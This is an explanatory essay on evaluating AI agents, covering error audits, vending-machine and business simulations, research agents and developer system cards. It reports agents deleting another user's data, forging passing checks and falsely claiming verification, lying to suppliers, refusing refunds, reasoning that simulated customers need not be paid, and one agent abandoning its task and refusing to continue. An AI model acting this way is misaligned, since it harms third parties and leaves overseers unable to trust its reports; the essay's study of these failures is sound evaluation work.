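The gain on Terminal-Bench is large, but it amounts to only seven or eight tasks because the benchmark has just 89. On SWE-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved 76.8% with single attempts, only 1.2 points below the attempts Scout chose. Scout chooses by estimating whether a whole run is correct, so these results don't directly test whether it can find the faulty step. The method also requires attempts that can be discarded, such as four bad versions of a program, so it can't be used when an attempt has lasting effects, such as spending a shop's rent money on a purchase.

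### Harm in runs that passed

One agent in the study ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished the build, and the run counted as solved.

Rahman and colleagues audited every run for such actions, including the successful ones. They flagged 65, none of which the task required. Three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. A keyword search would have missed 77% of them, and 54% were at steps that the annotations marked as correct. This follows from the definition of an error, because deleting someone else's experiment doesn't lead the agent away from finishing its own task. An evaluator who looks only for the first mistake can therefore miss the most harmful action in a run.

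Irreversible destruction was rare in the roughly 1,150 solved runs. One judge model found it in 3 of them (0.3%) and the other in 14 (1.2%). The rate could be quite different in ordinary use, because the benchmarks ran in isolated environments, where an agent has less to destroy than on a company's live systems.

Some agents also faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check, most often in open-ended tasks without an automatic test. A correct answer can hide a milder version of this. In one run described in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the agent gave the right essay title but falsely claimed to have independently verified every condition. Many of the judge setups reported no errors in that run, apparently because the answer was right.

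### How far to trust a breakdown

Rahman and colleagues had a second judge model classify the errors to check the first judge's labels. The two judges' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for the family of an error and 0.64 for whether it was a root or cascade error, but only 0.30 for its exact category.

Kappa can be turned back into plain agreement:

agreement = chance agreement + kappa × (1 − chance agreement)

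If both judges used the families in the proportions given above, they would agree by chance about 28% of the time, so a kappa of 0.66 means they agreed on about 76% of errors. For exact categories, if we assume chance agreement is 5%, a kappa of 0.30 means they agreed on about a third of errors.

In the phantom delivery, for example, the list's 88 categories include five that could fit the agent's belief: "false assumption", "unchecked state", "hallucinated state", "misread observation" and "false memory of step". Each describes a different cause, and the record may not show which one is right. Both judges were Gemini models, so they may share biases that raise their agreement without making either more accurate.

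Rahman and colleagues therefore draw their conclusions from families of mistakes rather than exact categories. Their claim that a flawed strategy is the most common mistake deserves less weight for the same reason. The totals may vary less than the individual labels because some disagreements cancel out, but two judges with different habits can still produce different totals from the same runs.

Other studies found similar problems. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models the same answers and definitions, and they still disagreed about detailed causes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models could sometimes recover broad categories but struggled with fine ones. Agreement seems to be higher when the list of categories is shorter. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), MAST's original check used 14 categories and found agreement between a model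 and human experts at a kappa of 0.77.

A claim that 12% of an agent's failures come from one narrow cause therefore means little unless the study reports how well its judges agreed on that cause. Comparing two agents is safer if the same judge labelled both, but the judge may still respond differently to each agent's writing style. Even good agreement doesn't show that the named cause produced the failure, and very few studies test whether it did. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp had models review 41 papers on agent failures, one reviewer found a single paper that restored a run partway through and continued it with the same agent, and the other found three.

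## Strategic decisions in running a business

Researchers test judgement over long periods with simulated businesses like the shop that spent its rent money on 2,800 units. The owner must decide what to charge, how much stock to hold, how much cash to keep back, how hard to bargain and when to abandon a plan, with no rule to follow. The effects of these choices can take weeks to appear, and the obvious measure of success can be misleading.

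For example, a price cut can raise sales but lower profit. Suppose a can of soda costs the owner of a vending machine $1 and ten cans a day sell at $2, for a daily profit of $10. If cutting the price by 10% raises sales by 20%, the machine sells 12 cans a day at $1.80, and profit falls to 12 × $0.80 = $9.60. An owner who tracked only the number of cans sold would think the price cut had worked.

### A vending machine with $500

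In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. They founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It can search the web, exchange e-mails with wholesalers, and check its balance and storeroom. For physical work, it instructs a second agent, which fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. Each action moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

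When the agent e-mails a wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply using information about the real company. Goods arrive a few days after an order. A program calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week, the season and the variety of goods on offer, then adds random noise.

A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens, so it has a notepad and databases for storing older information. The score is the agent's final net worth, including its cash, any money still in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price. Each model was meant to have five runs. The human baseline comes from one person who played once, for five hours, with no prior knowledge of the task.

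| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, but it sold nothing in its worst run. The human was still selling when their only run ended after 67 simulated days, so Sonnet had more time to earn. A single run also can't show how much people's results vary. The human thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried, which is plausible but untested.

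In its best run, Sonnet tracked its daily sales and noticed that weekends were busier, which the human had missed. But when the machine ran low, it kept ordering new goods even though it had stock in storage. The scoring counted unsold goods at the full price the agent had paid, which hid part of this mistake. GPT-4o mini made the pricing error. It sold 473 units on average, compared with the human's 344, but ended with only $582.

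### How a late delivery ended a business

Most of the collapses began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date estimated in a wholesaler's e-mail. The goods sometimes came later that day, so the second agent reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. Checking again that afternoon would have solved the problem.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated the missing goods as a system failure. It also believed that the run would end after ten days without sales, but the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. It wrote to executives and a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it had closed the business. When it was still charged the $2 daily fee, it reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime and refused to continue. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

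The false belief about the delivery would alone have cost the agent a few hours of sales. The agent then mistook the delay for a system failure and decided to close, giving up everything the business could still have earned. An evaluator who labelled only the first mistake would record a false premise and miss the step that did most of the damage.

Other models responded differently to much the same mistake. o3-mini looked for someone who could fix the problem, then for about 1,300 messages wrote its commands as ordinary sentences, which the software couldn't carry out. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before the goods arrived, and accused the wholesaler of keeping its money. It threatened legal action, with notice that went from 30 days to one second. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered after the agent noticed that the delivery e-mail was dated later than its attempt to restock.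 The agent then filled the machine and made some sales.

### Collapse and the context window

Backlund and Petersson concluded that the breakdowns don't stem from the limits of the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. They compared the day each model's 30,000-token window filled up with the day its sales stopped. Across nine models, the correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

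That correlation is weak evidence because it depends on one model, and it rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical to the cent, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Even the higher correlation wouldn't prove that a full memory stops sales. A model that gets through more simulated days per message will fill its memory and stop selling on later days, whether or not one causes the other.

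The individual cases are better evidence that an overlong text can't explain all the collapses. Haiku stopped selling after 8 days on average, long before its memory filled up on day 32, and Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full. GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000. Forgetting could still explain some of the later collapses, because the oldest messages drop out once the memory is full.

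### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the task to a full year and scores only the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts. Some suppliers overcharge or try to substitute something worse than what they offered. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

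Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The table shows selected results from the 23 September 2026 leaderboard and the share of that estimate each model reached.

| Model | Average balance | Spread | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | 18% |
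| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | ± $373 | 12% |

A ± figure can mean the typical distance of one run from the average or the uncertainty of the average. If it means the distance of one run, Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about four times the uncertainty in the difference, so it's very unlikely to be luck. If it means the uncertainty of the average, the lead is less than twice the uncertainty in the difference and could be due to chance. The $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is too small to distinguish from chance in either case.

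The next day, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. The post lists six runs per model, but the leaderboard lists five. A year's run cost $104 in model fees for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for Astra, so Astra's lead of $1,087 over GPT-6 Sol shrinks to $381 after fees.

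A weaker model can now run its business all year without collapsing and still earn much less than the best models. Andon Labs says that the best models use tools at a steady rate all year and get their goods at good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, says that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in a benchmark where AI systems run a vending machine for a year, after suspecting all year that it was in a test. It recalled details of the benchmark's paper and assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged. The suspicion was correct, since the test does include such bankruptcies, but an agent that loses a supplier needs another one whether or not it is being tested. Fable 5.2 bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices.

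### When lying pays

Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. For a machine that sells ten sodas a day, saving 35 cents a can adds up to about $1,280 a year. That is nearly the whole gap between the final balances of Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so one successful lie could produce a gap of this size.

A false price can also be an honest mistake, because models often misremember prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. By this standard, all three September models lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds.

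GPT-6 Astra achieved a high score without ever lying, according to Andon Labs. But the company's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 engaged in less price-fixing than earlier models and also earned less. Other differences between the models could explain the lower earnings.

Agents may also behave differently in a simulated shop than in a real one because they can identify the customers as simulated. The developer conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) published slides from an Andon Labs talk that show Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

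### Claude's shop in an office

In 2025 Anthropic had a modified version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money over time in its first phase. Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, which was a false premise about itself. Employees also goaded it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. That looks more like poor judgement, although Claudius may also have been wrong about what the cubes cost.

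Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a vending business. The company expected a better set-up to fix some of Claudius's errors and more intelligent models to fix others.

The shop became profitable in the second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits both new models and new tools, but reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained. Because the models and tools both changed, it is unclear from the before-and-after results how much each contributed. To separate their effects, Anthropic would have needed to run the old model with the new tools and the new models with the old tools, under similar demand.

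Vending-Bench 2 gives every model the same kind of tools, so its results give some idea of how much a better model helps without better tools. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, less than a tenth of its starting money, and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537. A gain that large makes it plausible that the new models mattered a good deal in Anthropic's shop, but a simulated year can't show how much a new tool or procedure helped there.

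### Larger simulated companies

Running a company with employees adds commitments that are harder to reverse. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated startup to run for a year, starting with $200,000. The agents chose contracts and managed staff while the payroll grew and some clients acted in bad faith. Only three of the twelve models consistently finished with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, while GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million and cost an eleventh as much to run. One common failure was trying to do too much at once.

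Each model had only three runs. A model with a 50% chance of making money in any one run would make money in all three 12.5% of the time, so one or two out of twelve such models would look consistently profitable by luck. The leaders' averages, which were six times the starting capital, are much harder to explain by luck.

In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents run a fictional company for 500 days and have to find useful signals in noisy databases. Most leading models struggled to finish without going bankrupt. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents trade with one another for 90 days as coffee farmers, roasters and retailers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but an agent's profit in such a market also depends on how well the others bargain.

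Alibaba's Qwen team designed *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) to make results easier to reproduce. An agent runs several online shops for a year. Fixed rules determine what customers buy and return and which prices suppliers accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview finished with ¥416,252, the most of any open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and 38% more than GLM 5.2. It got lower prices from suppliers as it placed repeat orders, which suggests that it learned from experience. The Qwen team built both the benchmark and this model, so an independent test would be useful.

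### Finding out where the money went

False beliefs, arithmetic errors, poor strategy, luck and willingness to break rules all affect an agent's final profit, so it is hard to tell from profit alone why an agent failed. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run vending machines at several sites, makes the same point about final outcomes in general.

Regret measures how much a choice costs compared with the best one available. Let V(s) be the average final balance that the best policy would reach from situation s, using only the information the agent could have. Let Q(s, a) be the average if the agent takes action a and follows the best policy from then on. Then

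regret of action a = V(s) − Q(s, a)

Adding up the regret over a run separates bad decisions from luck:

final balance = V(start) − total regret + luck

Suppose the shop would end the year with $12,000 on average under the best policy, but only $4,000 after the order for 2,800 units, because it would probably miss its rent. That order has a regret of $8,000. If demand surges and the shop ends with $13,000, luck contributed $9,000 (12,000 − 8,000 + 9,000 = 13,000). The final balance would make the order look excellent even though it was a poor decision.

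Regret can also be divided between a false belief and the choice that followed it. Suppose the shop earns $1 on each of its 20 daily sales, and the agent believes in a delivery that never happened. Ordering nothing is the best choice given that belief, so the $280 lost over 14 days of empty shelves is due to the belief. If the agent then finds the shelves empty and closes the shop instead of reordering, that choice loses another $3,000 over the 150 days after the new stock would have arrived. In Sonnet's shortest run, the choice probably also lost far more than the false belief.

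Regret is hard to measure because it requires knowing the best policy. *STOCKTAKE* can compare agents with an ideal manager because its environment is simple enough to calculate the best policy. The $63,000 estimate for Vending-Bench 2 is a rough substitute. It implies that Astra's average regret is about $47,500 over the year, but doesn't show which decisions caused it. *Business Arena* (2026) evaluates individual decisions more directly in a realistic marketplace, by comparing the opportunities available with what the agent did about them. It also notes that a simpler market is easier to evaluate but leaves out much of what makes business hard.

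Repeated runs from the same starting state help measure luck. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the same actions always bring the same sales, so differences between runs come mainly from the agent. In Vending-Bench, they could also come from random demand or variation in GPT-4o's replies. An evaluator can separate these sources by running the agent several times with the customers' random numbers fixed, then replaying one agent's orders and prices with different random numbers. However, a fixed market may happen to suit one agent's strategy in every run.

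An evaluator could test whether the false belief caused Sonnet's collapse by restarting the agent from a corrected state and comparing the results with placebo runs like those of Canale and Soulis. The restart could begin on the morning when Sonnet found no goods to stock, with some copies of the agent, but not others, told that the delivery would arrive that afternoon.

The same approach could estimate how much of the profit depended on suppliers believing a lie. The evaluator would restart a run just before Opus 5.5 invented its $1.00 soda quote, this time with a supplier that asks to see an invoice before matching any quote, and measure how far the final balance fell below the original run's.

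## Judgement in open-ended research

An agent running a simulated business can check its bank balance, but a researcher often has no such measure of progress. The question may be loosely stated, one experiment can take days, and a disappointing result may mean either that the idea is wrong or that the test was too small. The researcher has to decide which ideas to test properly, when to give up on one, and whether the answer is worth publishing.

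Most evaluations of AI research avoid these decisions by giving the agent a number to improve, such as the speed of a program. In others, developers submit agent-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. Acceptance is a noisy measure. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that get in.

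### Papers graded by people who had studied the same question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a third method, which they call shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the result like a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had worked on the question for months.

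They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's "personas" (stable patterns of behaviour) by changing its parameters. The other was about building an alarm that detects when changes in the data have made a model such as TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, less accurate. The alarm has to work without the correct answers and ignore harmless changes.

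Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, agent software that works with models from different companies. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits, web access, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could send drafts to a second agent that saw only the finished paper and a review form, and to three outside AI review tools.

The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The researchers intervened to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite.

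The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, giving the personas paper 2 and the TabPFN paper 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). But they found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, so the projects went wrong after that point.

### Five ways the projects went wrong

One of the five failure modes Kirgis and colleagues identified was a poor sense of what a publishable result requires. The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so the agent drew an invalid inference from true premises. It also showed poor judgement by building a paper on that conclusion when it had time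 to test it further.

The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of AI review, and each ended in a "weak reject". It narrowed its claims and added caveats but didn't rethink the study. The final AI review made nearly the same objection as Nguyen, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work. The reviews mixed serious points like this with many minor ones, and the agent gave both similar weight.

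A third problem was that the agents failed to backtrack. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course again, although it had more than 100 hours left. It had rejected them after small tests, which can easily miss a real effect. If a test detects a working idea only 40% of the time, an agent that tests each idea once will discard 60% of its good ones. Because the agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, rejecting ideas too quickly left them with the weakest.

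The agents also managed their resources badly. The personas agent spent just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their spending and had been told to use what remained. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents don't know how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people. If so, the poor decision to stop early came from a false premise about the agent's own speed.

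Finally, the agents ignored instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, one over the limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. One agent never used its paid credit for the strongest review tool. The agents also had a rule to explore for 48 hours before writing, but the personas agent planned only 42 hours and stopped after five. This is weaker evidence of disobedience because the rule allowed a second agent to waive the wait.

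Some of these lapses may have happened because the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time the OpenClaw bug forced a reset. There were 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the run with far more resets failed in the same ways. But two runs on different questions can't show much about the effect of resets.

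The co-authors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. A repair test could help separate these explanations by restarting the TabPFN agent at hour 14 with an approach chosen by Nguyen. If the agent ran another small test and gave up again, a better starting idea wouldn't be enough.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more appealing. When a repeat experiment seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

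### What two papers can show

Two rejections say little about how often agents fail. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time. To find the highest success rate p that is compatible with two failures at 95% confidence, set

(1 − p)² = 0.05

This gives p = 0.78, so the rejections alone rule out only success rates above 78%. The grades are more informative because both papers scored well below 4, the minimum for acceptance. The logs show how a capable agent can go wrong even when its experiments run properly.

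The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions with their own methods. The review of the personas paper includes a side comment, marked as unsuitable for a real review, that the AI's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". This criticism isn't fair, because the agent had never seen the reviewer's own paper. But the graders' preference for their own methods doesn't explain the invalid conclusion in the TabPFN paper or the extra pages.

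Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, and one co-wrote the original TabPFN paper. The team disclosed this and released the reviews so that others could check its interpretation. The study's design may also have encouraged weak papers, because an agent had to submit something even if all its ideas had failed. No human researcher attempted the questions under the same six-day limit, so the study can't show how much of the shortfall was due to the deadline.

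It also leaves open how useful the agents' own AI reviewers were. They never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders did, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. Tests that contain only flawed questions have this problem too.

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a dataset with a real change, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial ones. It still ran experiments that were too small to be informative, and it made no novel contribution.

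It also misjudged its budget in the opposite direction, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas before scaling up any of them. The repeat makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software caused the failures, but it adds no new research question.

### Cheaper and more numerous attempts

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four research attempts with older models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude Code for experiments. Three failed during experiments or evaluation. One was meant to combine two existing methods for planning inside a learned model of the world. When training hit its limits after 1% of the steps, the agent replaced the new part of the design with a simpler, standard method. The code might then have worked, but it would no longer have tested the idea.

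Trehan and Chopra report that agents often treated slow training as an error to fix. Rewriting the code would make sense if a long run were a sign that it was broken, so part of this failure began with a false premise. Their agents switched to easier projects because of technical problems, whereas those in the NeurIPS experiment did so after weak results and bad reviews.

The fourth attempt produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. The human reviewer gave it a borderline accept. However, people chose the final ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers had inspired them, and people also ended most of the failed experiments and helped to edit the text. The acceptance therefore doesn't show that the agents could have made those choices themselves.

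An evaluator can also remove much of the ambiguity and provide quick feedback. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five highly rated conference papers from 2025, removed the new method from each, and kept the data, the older methods to beat, and the scoring program, which the agent could run whenever it liked. An agent using GPT-5 completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs. In that run, it also beat the paper's own new method.

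If the runs were independent, 1 success in 15 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The agents also had at most 24 hours and a small budget. Still, slow feedback can't fully explain why agents do badly at research if they also fail when they have a scoring program. Garikaparthi and colleagues noted impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak hypotheses, and Kirgis and colleagues later noted similar problems in newer models.

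The largest of these studies is *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026). They had three agents each write three papers per area in 13 areas of computer science, 117 in total. An AI reviewer first scored the manuscripts from 0 to 10. The researchers then compared the reported results with the agents' files and checked whether the references existed.

| Agent | Average manuscript score | Papers with results that didn't match the files | Papers with invented references |
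|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 77% | 72% |

Claude Code's average was slightly above the 5.42 average that the same reviewer gave to human submissions to ICLR 2025, another leading conference. But the reviewer could barely distinguish good papers from bad ones. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, whereas human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points.

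Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. Codex mostly reported its results accurately but ran studies that were too small, which shows poor judgement about what evidence a claim needs. Kimi Code's mismatched results are worse for readers, who would base further work on false numbers. The papers cost about $9 each and took 4 to 13 hours on average, depending on the agent, so they are better evidence of what agents produce with little guidance than of the best they can do.

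### Predicting which research will succeed

Researchers would waste less time if they could tell in advance which ideas would work. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability, scientific forecasting, in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions for six models. The main results cover advances that became public after each model's training data ended.

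GPT-5.4 correctly identified the approach behind an advance from four options 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it correctly predicted whether a particular advance would happen by a given date only 49.1% of the time. The best model at this scored 52.6%, below the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

A model can know the field and still get the outcome wrong, as GPT-5.4 did on one pair of questions. The real finding was that certain drugs could strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing the opioids' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 wrongly predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely. It then wrongly predicted that researchers would show an altered version in which the drugs did not strengthen the pain relief.

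Difficulty predicting the future may not fully explain the yes-or-no scores. GPT-5.4 did only 1.2 points better on advances from before its training data ended, which it could in principle have learned about. It may not have learned those details, or the altered claims may be very hard to tell from the real ones. Access to earlier research improved the models' forecasts but didn't remove the problem.

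The questions also concern other people's published advances, whereas researchers choosing their own project can run a small experiment and change course. Still, the models' open-ended proposals show a gap similar to the one in the NeurIPS experiment. GPT-5.4's proposed methods were fairly plausible, but they scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the methods that scientists used. The proposals might still have worked, since a problem can have more than one solution.

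### What developers say about their own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model announced in April, gives examples of mistakes from the company's own work. In one, the model and an employee were simplifying software that sends messages to Claude. The software inserted a placeholder reply between consecutive user messages, and the employee wanted to confirm that this was unnecessary.

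The model correctly agreed but invented a possible reason for the placeholder. It then reversed its answer, citing a rule it remembered from Anthropic's documentation that user messages and replies must alternate. When the staff member asked for a test, the system accepted two user messages in a row.

The second answer's premise was false because the remembered rule was out of date. The inference was valid, because the software would need the placeholder if messages had to alternate. The model also showed poor judgement by giving two confident explanations before trying a test that took a single request. Up-to-date documentation would have corrected the premise, but the model might still rely on its memory the next time a quick test was available.

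In another example, the model had to make a program faster. After it had finished optimising, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement. It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as its new best, although its notes put the typical time at about 7.58. Anthropic describes the record as roughly two standard deviations below normal. If the measurements follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of runs, or three or four in 160, would be that fast by chance, so the record, though real, was not evidence of an improvement.

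Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. The model's reported weaknesses included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, research taste and checking its own work. Anthropic suspects that a follow-up conversation would have lowered these estimates, as happened with an earlier model, but it didn't hold one this time.

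Staff also claimed early on that the model had independently produced major research contributions. Closer examination showed that the contributions were real but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up mainly on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

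Anthropic reported all of this itself, and it has reasons both to overstate and to understate its models' abilities. It sells the models, but one that could replace its research staff would cross a threshold in its safety policy. Outside testers did find similar weaknesses. An early version of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, but it misjudged the quality of its ideas and drew overconfident conclusions, though it had very little time.

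### Evidence of progress

In the same test, Mythos Preview found four of the five insights, a clear improvement on Claude Opus 4.6, which found only two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. They also warned that the task was unusually easy to check, with a clear goal and fairly quick feedback.

Agents have made some of their best progress on research with a measurable goal. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on agents that looked for better ways to train a stronger model under the supervision of a weaker one. This is a problem in alignment research because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' reported results were better than people's in a limited comparison. A program could score each attempt by the trained model's performance,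 so the agents didn't have to decide what counted as success.

Anthropic also said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and covers work done under human supervision. It isn't directly comparable with the NeurIPS experiment, because a model can lead a project even when a person has already chosen its aim and measure of success.

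That month, OpenAI reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of those successful tasks without help, and the share is lower still when failed tasks are counted. If they succeeded at 80% of tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 40% without help. How much this matters depends on what the people did, since supplying a missing password requires far less judgement than choosing a new hypothesis.

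## Whether failures are random or systematic

Evaluators can also sort errors by whether they repeat. An agent that fails a task in the same way ten times out of ten has a systematic fault, and an eleventh attempt will probably fail too. If it fails only three times out of ten, trying again will probably work. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from a single run, so they have to run the same task many times.

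### Bias, variance and incoherence

Suppose a question has the numerical answer y. A model answers it many times, and its answers f have the average m. The error of any one answer splits into two parts:

f − y = (f − m) + (m − y)

Squaring this and averaging over all the answers gives three terms. One of them, 2(m − y) × average of (f − m), is zero, because the distances of the answers above and below their own average cancel out. That leaves

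average of (f − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (f − m)²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far off the model is on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much its answers scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

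The table shows three models answering a question whose true answer is 100.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 110 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The first two models are off by 10 every time, so they have the same mean squared error but opposite incoherence. A model that answered 99 or 101 would also have an incoherence of 1, although its mean squared error would be only 1. Incoherence describes the makeup of a model's errors rather than their size, so a low value doesn't mean that the model is accurate.

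### The "Hot Mess" experiments

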